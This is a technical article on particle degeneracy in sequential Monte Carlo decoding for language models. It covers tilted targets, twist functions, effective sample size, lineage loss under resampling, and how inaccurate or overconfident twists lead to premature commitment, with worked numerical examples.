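# Particle degeneracy and premature commitment in sequential Monte Carlo decoding

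## How does sequential Monte Carlo decoding work, and what is it meant to sample?

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) decoding generates text from a language model when some texts are preferred over others. It writes several partial texts, called particles, in parallel, scores them as they grow, and repeatedly copies those with high scores and drops those with low ones. The general algorithm, also called particle filtering, is much older than language models. SMC decoding is meant to sample texts from a probability distribution that favors high reward but otherwise stays close to the language model, rather than to find the single best text. If the scores are wrong or there are few particles, the copies may soon all descend from one or two early partial texts, and the output then depends on a choice made before there was much evidence for it.

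Researchers have applied SMC to traditional language-processing tasks since at least 2011. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) brought it to large language models in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*. Their method lets users write constraints on a text as a short program and uses SMC to generate texts that meet them. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to supply the scores.

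### The tilted target

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Write $p_0$ for the base model, meaning the language model before any reward comes in. The probability of a whole text $x_{1:T}$ of $T$ tokens is the product of its next-token probabilities:

$$p_0(x_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_0(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1}).$$

Now suppose a function $r(x)$ rates finished texts. The tilted target is the distribution

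$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(x)\,\phi(x), \qquad \phi(x) = \exp(\beta r(x)), \qquad Z = \sum_x p_0(x)\,\phi(x).$$

The function $\phi$ is the final potential, $\beta \ge 0$ is the tilt strength, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If one text's reward is $\Delta$ higher than another's, the tilt multiplies the odds of the first text over the second by $\exp(\beta\Delta)$. Texts with equal reward have the same relative probabilities as under the base model.

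The final potential can also be a 0/1 test, such as whether a program compiles. In that case, $\sigma$ is the base model conditioned on passing the test. One could sample from it by generating whole texts and discarding the failures, but Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* that this takes $1/Z$ attempts per success on average. This is impractical for rare properties. In an experiment on toxic stories, Zhao and colleagues found that a single success could take hundreds of thousands of attempts.

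Why sample from $\sigma$ instead of maximising $r$? The usual justification runs through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log (q(x)/p_0(x))]$, which measures how far a distribution $q$ has moved from $p_0$ and equals zero only when the two coincide. Consider choosing $q$ to earn a high expected reward while paying a penalty for this divergence. A few lines of algebra, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out in full, give

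$$\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{p_0(x)\,e^{\beta r(x)}}{q(x)}\right] = \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\sigma).$$

The term with $Z$ does not depend on $q$, so the best choice is the one that brings the last divergence to zero, namely $q = \sigma$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads this as an updating of beliefs, with $p_0$ as the prior and $\exp(\beta r)$ as the evidence, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same reading. (A warning about notation: these papers write $\beta$ for the weight on the penalty, which is $1/\beta$ here. A large $\beta$ in their formulas means a mild tilt.)

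$\beta$ sets how far the output may move from the base model. Suppose there are two possible texts, a common one with probability 0.9 and reward 0, and a rare one with probability 0.1 and reward 1. At $\beta = 1$ the rare text's probability rises to 0.23, at a divergence of 0.07 from the base model. At $\beta = 3$ it rises to 0.69, at a divergence of 1.0. Pure maximisation outputs the rare text every time, at a divergence of 2.3. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that without a penalty for divergence, the objective depends only on expected reward. Under a pass/fail reward, a system that always outputs the same passing text then scores at least as well as any other.

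Searching for the most probable text can also fail, by returning a short completion that the model would rarely produce. Lew and colleagues gave a model the prompt "The Fed says" and found that a wide beam search, which keeps the highest-probability partial texts at each step, could settle on the one-word completion "no". The model gives "no" a probability of only about 8 in a million, still more than any single long completion gets, because the probability of long completions is spread over an enormous number of variants. In *Rollout Roulette*, Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) argue that sampling should also be more robust to imperfect rewards, because errors in the reward model affect the peak of a distribution more than the bulk of it. On mathematics problems, their particle method improved 4 to 16 times faster with added computation than deterministic search did. This is evidence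 that the method solves problems well, but accuracy on mathematics does not measure how closely the outputs follow $\sigma$.

### Why prefixes need scores

The reward in $\phi$ is known only when the text is finished, but the model has to pick the first token before then. Drawing that token with the right probability requires knowing how its continuations will score. Lew and colleagues illustrate the problem, again with "The Fed says" and a rule that no word may exceed five letters. If only tokens that immediately break the rule are blocked, the model can still write "mortg", which is within the limit but can't be completed as "mortgage" without exceeding it.

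What is the right probability for a prefix, meaning the first $t$ tokens of a text? Sum the tilted target over every way of finishing it:

$$\sigma(x_{1:t}) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x_{t+1:T}} p_0(x_{1:T})\,\phi(x_{1:T}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x_{1:t})\,\underbrace{\sum_{x_{t+1:T}} p_0(x_{t+1:T}\mid x_{1:t})\,\phi(x_{1:T})}_{\psi^*_t(x_{1:t})}.$$

The quantity under the brace is the optimal twist. It is the expected final potential of the prefix when the base model writes the rest:

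$$\psi^*_t(x_{1:t}) = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[\phi(x_{1:T}) \mid x_{1:t}\big].$$

A twist $\psi_t$ is any non-negative score of a prefix used to estimate this. For a 0/1 test, the optimal twist is the chance of eventually passing. Suppose the base model picks between two opening tokens with equal probability, and 10% of texts that start with the first token pass the test, compared with 30% of those that start with the second. Then $Z = 0.2$, and under the tilted target the openings have probabilities $0.5 \times 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.25$ and 0.75. A method that always chose the second token would therefore not sample from the tilted target.

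Splitting off one token from the sum gives a recursion:

$$\psi^*_t(x_{1:t}) = \sum_{x_{t+1}} p_0(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})\,\psi^*_{t+1}(x_{1:t+1}), \qquad \psi^*_T = \phi.$$

Under the optimal twist, the score of a prefix is the average score of its one-token extensions. In reinforcement learning, this relation is called a Bellman equation and the optimal twist is called a value function. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, describe the optimal twist as a "look-ahead" evaluator. Multiplying all the scores at one step by the same constant has no effect, because only the relative scores of prefixes at that step matter.

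If the optimal twist $\psi^*$ were available, particles would be unnecessary, because drawing each token with probability $p_0(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})\,\psi^*_{t+1}(x_{1:t+1})/\psi^*_t(x_{1:t})$ would give an exact sample from $\sigma$. But computing $\psi^*$ exactly requires a sum over all possible continuations, which has about $10^{94}$ terms for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and only 20 tokens left to write. Sequential Monte Carlo therefore uses an approximate twist, often a network trained on the outcomes of sampled continuations, and uses particles to correct for its errors.

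### The algorithm

Importance sampling is the simplest correction. It draws $N$ whole texts from a convenient distribution $q$, called the proposal, and gives each the weight $p_0(x)\phi(x)/q(x)$. The weighted collection approximates $\sigma$ more closely as $N$ grows, but each text must be generated in full before it is weighted, even if its third token already ensured a negligible weight. SMC spreads the correction over the steps. It uses a series of intermediate targets proportional to $p_0(x_{1:t})\,\psi_t(x_{1:t})$, the last of which is $\sigma$ itself. It starts with $N$ empty particles of equal weight and $\psi_0 = 1$, then does the following at each step $t$.

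1. Extend. For each particle, draw the next token $x_t$ from the proposal $q(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})$ and append it.
2. Weight. Multiply the weight of each particle by the incremental weight
$$w_t = \frac{p_0(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})}{q(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})}\cdot\frac{\psi_t(x_{1:t})}{\psi_{t-1}(x_{1:t-1})},$$
with the true potential $\phi$ in place of $\psi_T$ at the last step.
3. Resample, if the resampling schedule calls for it. Draw $N$ particles with replacement from the current ones, each with probability proportional to its weight, and make all weights equal again.
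4. Finish. Once every text is complete, draw one of them with probability proportional to its weight, or keep the whole weighted set to estimate averages.

A step can be longer than one token. Loula and colleagues resample after each whole line when generating Python programs, and in work on mathematical reasoning, each step is usually one step of the solution.

When the base model itself proposes, the fraction of $p_0$ over $q$ equals one and the incremental weight is simply

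$$w_t = \frac{\psi_t(x_{1:t})}{\psi_{t-1}(x_{1:t-1})}.$$

When these ratios are multiplied along a whole text, the intermediate twists cancel, leaving $\phi(x_{1:T})$. This cancellation is the method's main attraction, because it means a bad twist does not change the distribution that the algorithm approaches as $N$ grows, as long as the twist never gives a zero to a prefix that could still succeed. Zhao and colleagues stress the related fact that the average weights give an unbiased estimate of $Z$ whatever the intermediate twists are. Neither fact guarantees much about a run with eight particles. The twists cancel along texts that reach the end, but a prefix dropped at step 3 because of a bad score never reaches the $\phi$ that would have corrected that score.

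Resampling is worth that risk when early signals are informative. Loula and colleagues compared SMC with importance sampling that used the same scores without resampling. On data-science code, database queries and molecule design, SMC matched or beat importance sampling with a tenth of the particles. On the remaining task, turning a described goal into a formal one, SMC did better with a fifth or half as many particles.

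### Who proposes and who scores

Three components are easy to confuse. The base model $p_0$ defines the target, the proposal $q$ draws the next token, and the twist $\psi_t$ scores the result. In the simplest set-up, the base model is also the proposal and the twist is used only to compute the weights, so the weights penalize a bad token only after a particle has sampled it.

A twist-guided proposal consults the twist beforehand:

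$$q(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1}) = \frac{p_0(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})\,\psi_t(x_{1:t})}{\sum_{x'} p_0(x'\mid x_{1:t-1})\,\psi_t(x_{1:t-1},x')}.$$

With this proposal, $w_t$ does not depend on the token just drawn. It equals the denominator above divided by $\psi_{t-1}(x_{1:t-1})$, which is the average score of the possible next tokens relative to the score of the prefix. Zhao and colleagues prove that no other proposal gives a one-step weight with lower variance. With the optimal twist, the recursion makes this weight the same for all particles, so resampling is unnecessary. With any other twist, the weights are still needed, because keeping the drawn tokens and discarding the weights is local tilting, which in general samples a different distribution from $\sigma$.

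In the toxic-story experiment, which used a very small model, importance sampling from the base model mostly failed to produce a single story above the toxicity threshold. Adding resampling with learned twists gave near-exact samples with enough particles, and the twist-guided proposal did so with orders of magnitude fewer. With that proposal, resampling neither helped nor hurt. However, the proposal requires the twist to score every token in the vocabulary at every step. A network can do this in one pass, but a test that runs code has to check each token separately. Loula and colleagues therefore put fast checks, such as grammar, into the proposal and apply slower ones through the weights.

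For reasoning tasks, the twist is often a process reward model, which is trained to score partial solutions, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the finished answer. Puri and colleagues have the language model propose each step of a solution and use a process reward model to set the weights. The term "process reward model" has two meanings, however. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) trains its model to give the probability that a step is correct, and notes that others use the term for the probability that the partial solution will end in a correct answer. A proof that opens with three correct lines that lead nowhere should score high under the first definition, but low as a twist. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the second definition in its theory and treats the process reward model as an estimate of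 the expected final reward under the base model, where the reward plays the role of $\phi$.

Even a perfect forward-looking score may need converting. Let $s$ be the probability that the base model finishes a prefix correctly. If $\phi$ is a 0/1 test of correctness, the optimal twist is $s$. If instead $\phi = \exp(\beta r)$, with $r = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the definition gives

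$$\psi^*_t = (1-s) + s\,e^{\beta} = 1 + s\,(e^{\beta}-1),$$

which is not $e^{\beta s}$, tempting as it is to put the score where the reward used to be. At $\beta = 3$ the optimal twist favours a prefix that is sure to succeed over one with an even chance by a factor of 1.9. The shortcut $e^{\beta s}$ favours it by 4.5.

### Effective sample size and one round of resampling

After a few steps without resampling a handful of particles may hold nearly all the weight, a condition called weight degeneracy, and the computation spent on the others is mostly wasted. The usual gauge is the effective sample size. With weights $W_1,\dots,W_N$ normalised to sum to one,

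$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} W_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size runs from 1, when one particle has all the weight, to $N$, when all particles have equal weight. It is meant to measure how many direct draws from the target would give estimates as precise as those from the $N$ weighted particles. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces this interpretation to work from the early 1990s. The formula only roughly approximates that number of draws.

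Take four particles, A to D, after the first step, with the base model proposing. Say the twist gives A a score of 0.35 and each of the others 0.05. Since $\psi_0 = 1$ the weights equal the scores, and normalised they are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Then

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{1}{0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01} = \frac{1}{0.52} \approx 1.9.$$

Many implementations, including the reward-guided decoder in *Sampling for Quality* (2026), resample when the ESS falls below a set threshold. Loula and colleagues suggest $N/3$, which is 1.3 here. The ESS is above that, so the particles would continue without resampling, but a threshold of $N/2$ would trigger it.

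Suppose the algorithm resamples. Four draws with replacement produce an average of 2.8 copies of A and 0.4 of each other prefix. The most likely outcome, with a probability of 41%, is three copies of A and one other prefix. There is a 24% chance that all four are copies of A, and a 0.8% chance that A disappears. If the draw is A, A, A and C, then B and D are gone, all weights return to 1/4, and the ESS returns to 4, although three of the four prefixes are now identical.

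The copies diverge at the next step, when the base model extends each one independently. Suppose the new scores are as follows.

| Particle | Score after step 1 | Score after step 2 | Incremental weight | Normalised weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first copy | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.26 |
| A, second copy | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| A, third copy | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.53 |

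C now holds more than half the weight, although two of the copies of A have higher scores. This is correct because A already received three of the four places for its high score, and dividing by the earlier score keeps that score from counting again. C's score has risen since resampling, while the scores of A's copies have at best stayed the same. The four prefixes descend from two earlier ones and now have an ESS of about 2.7.

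## What does resampling discard, and what does effective sample size miss?

The term "particle degeneracy" can mean either weight degeneracy, described above, or lineage loss, in which all the particles descend from a few early prefixes, even though their weights may be perfectly even. A lineage is the set of current particles that descend from the same initial particle. Resampling corrects weight degeneracy but causes lineage loss. Koskela, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems*, call lineage loss "path degeneracy" and treat the frequency of resampling as a balance between the two problems. The ESS measures only how even the weights are, so it can't detect lineage loss.

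### Uneven weights

Suppose the algorithm never resamples. Each particle's weight $W$ is then a product of $T$ incremental weights. Scale these to average one, let $v$ be the variance of each, and treat the steps as independent. Then $\mathbb{E}[W^2] = (1+v)^T$. Elvira and colleagues trace the ESS formula back to the approximation $N/(1+\mathrm{Var}\,W)$, which gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{N} \approx \frac{1}{(1+v)^{T}}.$$

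A variance of 0.1 means that a typical incremental weight lies about 30% above or below the average. Even with this small variation, after 100 steps it would take about 14,000 particles ($1.1^{100}$) to match one direct draw from the target.

When the base model proposes, the twists cancel along a finished text and the weight is just the final potential $\phi$. If $\phi$ is a 0/1 test that a fraction $Z$ of texts pass, the formula gives an ESS of about $NZ$, the expected number of passing texts. A test that one text in 14,000 passes would therefore give the same ESS as a variance of 0.1 over 100 steps. Because the twists cancel, a bad twist can also make the weights very uneven at step 50 without making them uneven at the end, provided that no resampling happens in between.

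With few particles, the ESS computed from a run understates the problem. For 16 particles, the approximation above gives 0.001, but the computed ESS can't fall below 1. If the log-weights are roughly normal, it would typically be about 2. Elvira and colleagues count this lower bound among the formula's defects.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a more direct answer to how many samples importance sampling needs. If $q$ is the proposal for whole texts, the number is roughly

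$$\exp\big(\mathrm{KL}(\sigma\,\|\,q)\big).$$

They prove that a sample well above this size gives accurate averages, and that a sample well below it probably fails even to estimate the average of the constant 1. The factor by which the sample must be above or below this size depends on how much $\log(\sigma/q)$ varies between texts drawn from $\sigma$. The KL divergence adds up over tokens, so longer texts need more samples. If the tilt adds 0.05 to the divergence per token, a text of 200 tokens has a divergence of 10 and needs about 22,000 samples.

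This threshold can be far below the one the ESS suggests. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) connects the ESS to the $\chi^2$-divergence, which is the variance of the scaled weights, and shows that a sample much larger than $1+\chi^2$ is enough. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ never exceeds $1+\chi^2$ and can be smaller by any factor, because a few rare, very large weights dominate the variance but have less effect on an average of logarithms. In the example with 100 steps and roughly normal log-weights, $1+\chi^2$ is 14,000 and $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ is about 120, give or take a factor of about 20. For a 0/1 test, both equal $1/Z$. In either case, the requirement grows exponentially with length if every token adds a similar amount of tilt.

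### What one resampling event discards

Resampling avoids this growth by copying particles to even out the weights every few steps. In many applications outside text, the duplication is temporary. Marion, Mathews and Schmidler (2018), in *Finite Sample Complexity of Sequential Monte Carlo Estimators*, analyse samplers in which every particle is a complete candidate solution. After resampling, several steps of a Markov chain change each copy at random until the copies have little in common. Plain SMC decoding only appends tokens, so two copies of a prefix will always share it.

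How many lineages survive? Take the scheme described earlier, with its $N$ independent draws, which is known as multinomial resampling. A lineage whose particles hold a total share $w$ of the weight misses a single draw with probability $1-w$, and misses all of them with probability $(1-w)^N$. Adding up the chances of survival gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{surviving lineages}] = \sum_{\text{lineages}} \big(1-(1-w)^N\big).$$

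*Keep the Lineages Alive* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) states this result for diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The argument depends only on the weights, so it also holds for ordinary language models. For the earlier example of four prefixes with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the formula gives 2.0 survivors. The next table applies it to 16 particles that each start their own lineage.

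| Weights before resampling | ESS before | ESS after | Expected surviving lineages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 16 | 16 | 10.3 |
| One at 0.305, the others equal | 8 | 16 | 9.0 |
| Eight at 1/8, the others near zero | 8 | 16 | 7.1 |
| One at 0.9, the others equal | 1.2 | 16 | 2.5 |

In the top row, the ESS is at its maximum before and after resampling, yet resampling removes more than a third of the lineages. With equal weights, the expected fraction lost approaches $1/e$, or about 37%, for large $N$. The two middle rows have the same ESS but lose different numbers of lineages.

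Ahmadi and colleagues also give a short proof that no formula based on the weights alone, as the ESS is, could do better. For any set of $N$ weights and any number $R$ from 1 to $N$, the particles can be labelled so that they belong to exactly $R$ lineages. The ESS is the same for every such labelling, so it contains no information about $R$. In the extreme case, which Elvira and colleagues mention, the population is $N$ copies of one particle, and the ESS after resampling is still $N$.

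When the weights are equal, an algorithm with an ESS threshold doesn't resample, but one that resamples at every step does. Some other resampling schemes keep every lineage in that case. With equal weights, each of the 16 lineages is equally likely to die out, so a single text drawn at the end of the run has the same distribution as it would without resampling. Losing lineages is a problem for someone who wants several different answers from one run, or an average over its particles. It is also a problem when the weights are wrong, because a lost lineage can't benefit from later and better evidence. If all the prefixes of a kind that deserved to survive are lost this way, the result is premature commitment.

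### Repeated events and common ancestors

The effect of many resampling events is easiest to see by tracing each particle at the end of a run back through its ancestors, one event at a time. Now and then two lines of descent meet in a common ancestor, and from there back they are one line. Population geneticists trace the ancestry of genes in the same way, and their standard model is the Kingman coalescent, in which every pair of lines merges at the same rate.

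In multinomial resampling, a given pair of new particles shares a parent with probability $\sum_i W_i^2$, where the $W_i$ are the normalised weights before the event. This equals $1/\mathrm{ESS}$, as Koskela and colleagues note in their 2018 paper. ESS measured just before resampling therefore gives some information about the loss at that event, while ESS measured afterwards gives none.

With equal weights the probability is $1/N$ per pair. While $k$ lines remain there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so the next merger takes about $2N/(k(k-1))$ events. The expected number of events back to a single common ancestor is then

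$$\sum_{k=2}^{N}\frac{2N}{k(k-1)} = 2N\left(1-\frac1N\right) = 2(N-1).$$

With 16 particles, all lineages merge into one after about 30 resampling events. Most are lost much sooner. On average, 10.3 lineages are left after one event and between three and four after eight, while the last two take about 16 events to merge. If a text has 100 steps and the algorithm resamples at each one, the 16 finished texts will typically share about their first 70 steps. With 32 particles, they would still share nearly 40.

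Unequal weights make lineages merge faster. If the ESS is 4 out of 16 before every resampling event, two lineages merge with probability 1/4 at each event, and all 16 particles are likely to share a common ancestor within roughly eight events.

It is unclear how well these figures apply to text. Koskela and colleagues proved in 2018 that the ancestry of a fixed number of particles approaches the Kingman coalescent as $N$ grows, under strong conditions on the weights and proposals. Their bounds confirm that the time to a common ancestor grows in proportion to $N$, but only loosely constrain the constant. Even if the weights vary only between half and double a reference value, the bounds run from about $N/8$ to $32N$. In simulations that violated the theorem's conditions, they tracked a noisy, randomly moving quantity with 8,192 particles, and the time to a common ancestor still followed the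 predicted pattern under multinomial resampling and three alternatives. Filters with as few as 128 particles gave similar results.

*Simple conditions for convergence of sequential Monte Carlo genealogies with applications* (2020) then gave a simpler condition for the same limit. *Genealogical processes of non-neutral population models under rapid mutation* (Koskela, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024) corrected a gap in the early proofs. Those proofs assumed that, once the number of offspring of each particle is known, which offspring belong to which parent is purely random. This fails when particles inherit their parents' advantages, since a particle with many children is then likely to have many grandchildren too. The corrected theorem requires particles to change fast enough that any advantage has vanished by the next merger. The simple link between merging and the ESS also fails in general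 over repeated events. Its replacement uses different weights, which account for how likely each parent was to produce the particle in question.

Text strongly violates that condition. The proof for multinomial resampling requires that every particle could have produced any particle of the next step with comparable probability, but a prefix of 50 tokens has only one possible parent, its own first 49. The figure of $2N$ events is therefore a rule of thumb for text, and inherited advantages will tend to make it too high. Suppose one of 16 prefixes, and then its descendants, receive twice the incremental weight of the others at every event. If the lineage doesn't die out early, it should hold more than 99% of the particles after about eleven events, compared with 30 events for takeover by chance.

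An optimal twist avoids persistent advantages of this kind. When the base model is the proposal, the recursion for $\psi^*$ implies that the incremental weight has mean one for every prefix, so a high-scoring prefix receives no more copies on average than any other. With an inaccurate twist, this mean can vary between prefixes, and resampling can keep favouring the same lineage.

### Good texts that were never sampled

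The ESS also misses any kind of text that no particle has reached, because it is computed only from the weights of the particles present. This happens whether or not particles have been copied.

Suppose that 1% of the base model's texts contain some rare feature and have a final potential of 1,000, while all other texts have a potential of 1. Then $Z$ is about 11, and texts with this feature make up 91% of the tilted target. If we draw 16 texts from the base model, there is an 85% chance that none has the feature. All the weights are then equal and the ESS is 16, its maximum, even though the sample misses 91% of the target. If exactly one text has the feature, it takes nearly all the weight and the ESS falls to 1.03, even though the sample now includes the kind of text that dominates the target.

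Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that this is typical of samples that are too small. The target raises the probability of a text $x$ by the factor $\sigma(x)/q(x)$. This factor averages one under $q$, so the probability that it exceeds $c$ for a single draw is at most $1/c$. Let $L = \mathrm{KL}(\sigma\|q)$, and suppose the sample has size $e^{L-t}$ for some $t>0$. The chance that it contains any text with a factor above $e^{L-t/2}$ is then at most $e^{-t/2}$. For large $t$ the sample almost certainly contains no such text, even if these texts carry nearly all of the target's probability. Reweighting can't repair this, because it only redistributes weight among the texts in the sample. Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against judging convergence by the sample variance, and the ESS is a simple function of the variance of the sampled weights.

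Even for texts that the sample covers, a single effective sample size can't be right for every purpose. Elvira and colleagues stress that the same weighted particles can estimate one average well, such as the length of an answer, and another very badly, such as the frequency of a rare error. The derivation of the formula also ignores the bias of weighted averages, which can be large when $N$ is small. It assumes independent draws from a single proposal, but particles are no longer independent after resampling.

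### What to log instead

The number of distinct initial particles from which the current particles descend measures lineage loss directly. Tracking it only requires giving each initial particle an index that its copies inherit. It is also useful to count distinct ancestors at later steps, because runs with the same number of initial ancestors can differ greatly in diversity. A run whose particles all share their first token but split into ten branches at the second has one initial ancestor, but it is much more diverse than a run whose particles share everything but the last line.

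The number of distinct outputs can differ from the number of lineages, because separate lineages may produce the same text and one lineage may branch into several texts. Ahmadi and colleagues found both effects. In one of their baseline settings, an average of 10.4 lineages ended in 5.9 distinct outputs, and in another, 1.6 lineages ended in 3.5. For mathematics, it makes sense to count distinct final answers as well, since differently worded solutions may reach the same answer.

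Logging how many particles leave no copies at each resampling event shows when the loss happens. With 16 equal weights, multinomial resampling removes 5.7 particles on average by chance alone, so a much higher number suggests uneven weights. The ESS is still worth recording just before each event. Since $1/\mathrm{ESS}$ is the chance that a pair merges, a running total of $1/\mathrm{ESS}$ gives a rough idea of how much ancestry the particles share. Under the coalescent approximation, two given particles are expected to have a common ancestor when the total reaches 1, and all of them when it is near 2. For text, this total probably underestimates the merging, for the reason given above, so counting ancestors directly is better where the software allows it.

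None of these counts shows whether the run missed a kind of text entirely. The most useful check for that is to repeat the whole run several times with different random seeds and compare the opening steps, final answers and estimates of $Z$. In the example with the rare feature, the true value of $Z$ is 11, but a run without resampling estimates it as 1 if it misses the rare kind and as 63 if it includes one rare text. Ten runs of 16 particles have an 80% chance of including at least one rare text, which would cause an obvious jump in the estimate.

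Elvira and colleagues think a second experiment of this sort almost always takes too much computation. That is a fair objection to repeating every run, but a developer can repeat runs for a small set of prompts before choosing the number of particles and the resampling schedule. Disagreement between the runs is clear evidence that each one is too small, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are large enough, because a kind of text that the base model writes once in a million attempts will almost certainly be missing from all ten.

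## How does an error in the twist turn a mild tilt into greedy local choice?

Every practical twist misjudges some prefixes. SMC can correct these errors because each new score replaces the previous one, but only for prefixes that are still in the population. Errors therefore do the most damage when there are few particles, and local tilting, which uses only one, cannot correct them.

### Unlimited particles

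Suppose the base model proposes the tokens, the algorithm resamples at every step, and the number of particles is unlimited. After resampling at step $t$, the share of particles with prefix $x_{1:t}$ is proportional to $p_0(x_{1:t})\,\psi_t(x_{1:t})$. The next step extends each prefix and multiplies its weight by the ratio of the new score to the old one:

$$p_0(x_{1:t})\,\psi_t(x_{1:t})\cdot p_0(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})\cdot\frac{\psi_{t+1}(x_{1:t+1})}{\psi_t(x_{1:t})} = p_0(x_{1:t+1})\,\psi_{t+1}(x_{1:t+1}).$$

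The old score cancels by telescoping, and the true potential replaces the twist at the last step. The finished texts therefore follow the tilted target even if every intermediate score was wrong.

Developers can therefore design the twist for efficiency. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) aims to generate sentences that contain a chosen grammatical construction. It rewards partial sentences that contain words typical of the construction, which makes the weights less variable without changing the target. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) uses the same cancellation for masked diffusion models.

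The prefixes at step $t$ can still be in the wrong proportions, since they follow $p_0\,\psi_t$ rather than the tilted target. If a twist cuts a good prefix to a millionth of its proper share, unlimited particles would still include plenty of copies, and later weights could restore that share. A population of eight will almost certainly have no copies left to reweight.

### The same error with eight particles

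Suppose the base model writes two types of prefix, A and B, equally often. When it finishes them, 20% of the A texts and 40% of the B texts pass a 0/1 test. The overall pass rate is $Z = 0.5\times0.2 + 0.5\times0.4 = 0.3$, so B should make up $0.2/0.3 = 2/3$ of the output. But suppose the twist scores A at 0.9 and B at 0.1.

Four of the eight particles have B prefixes, but together they hold only 10% of the weight, so multinomial resampling drops all four with probability $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$.

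Now suppose the next score is exactly right, at 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B. The incremental weight is $0.2/0.9 = 0.22$ for each copy of A and $0.4/0.1 = 4$ for each copy of B, so a surviving B prefix gets 18 times the weight of an A prefix. The outcome depends on how many copies of B are left:

| Copies of B after resampling | Probability | B's share of the new weight | The run's estimate of $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
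| 0 | 43% | 0 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 38% | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 15% | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| 3 or more | 4% | 0.92 or more | 0.82 or more |

B's share averages 0.44 across all runs, well below 2/3. In the runs where B survives, its share averages 0.77, which is too high and only partly offsets the runs where B is gone.

Averaged over many runs, the weights correct the error exactly in the raw totals. The expected number of surviving copies is 0.8 for B and 7.2 for A, with total weights of $0.8\times4 = 3.2$ and $7.2\times0.22 = 1.6$, which is the correct ratio of two to one. But each run divides its weights by their total before drawing a text, so a run that has lost B counts as much as any other. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes the same contrast for importance sampling, that the estimate of $Z$ is unbiased but the estimated distribution is biased for any finite number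 of particles. Someone who pools many runs can undo the bias by weighting each run by its estimate of $Z$. The runs without B then count for little, because their estimate is only 0.11.

With 32 particles, 16 of each type, the chance of losing B falls to $0.9^{32} = 0.034$, and B's average share rises to 0.61. Golowich and colleagues prove that adding particles reduces the sampling error for wrong twists in general, at a rate that depends on how wrong the twist is.

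If the algorithm had waited one more step before resampling, the bad scores would have cancelled and B would have held exactly 2/3 of the weight. The ESS before resampling is 4.9 out of 8, so an algorithm that resamples only below $N/2$ would have waited. If the twist instead repeats its bad scores at the second step, all the ratios equal one, so the error doesn't count twice. But a second resampling can still lose the last copies of B by chance, which raises the total probability of losing it from 43% to 58%.

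### Scores that rank correctly but exaggerate

The twist in this example ranks A and B the wrong way round. A twist can also rank every prefix correctly and still cause premature commitment, if it exaggerates the differences. A simple model of such overconfidence is

$$\psi_t = (\psi^*_t)^c, \qquad c > 1.$$

The odds of one prefix against another are then

$$\frac{p_0(B)}{p_0(A)}\left(\frac{\psi^*_t(B)}{\psi^*_t(A)}\right)^{c}.$$

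A and B are equally likely under the base model and B's true value is twice A's, so raising the optimal twist to the power $c$ gives odds of $2^c$ in favor of B. At $c=1$, B gets 67% of the weight and A keeps a third of the population, as it should. B's share rises to 80% for $c=2$, 94% for $c=4$ and 99.9% for $c=10$. With eight particles, four of each type, the probability that a single resampling step removes every A particle is 4% under the optimal twist and 62% under its fourth power.

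As $c$ grows, the base model's probabilities matter less. Suppose a rare prefix has a base probability of 1% and a true value of 0.5, and the only alternative has a value of 0.4. The rare prefix should make up 1.2% of the output, but it would make up 9% at $c=10$ and 89% at $c=30$. In the limit, resampling picks the prefix with the highest score.

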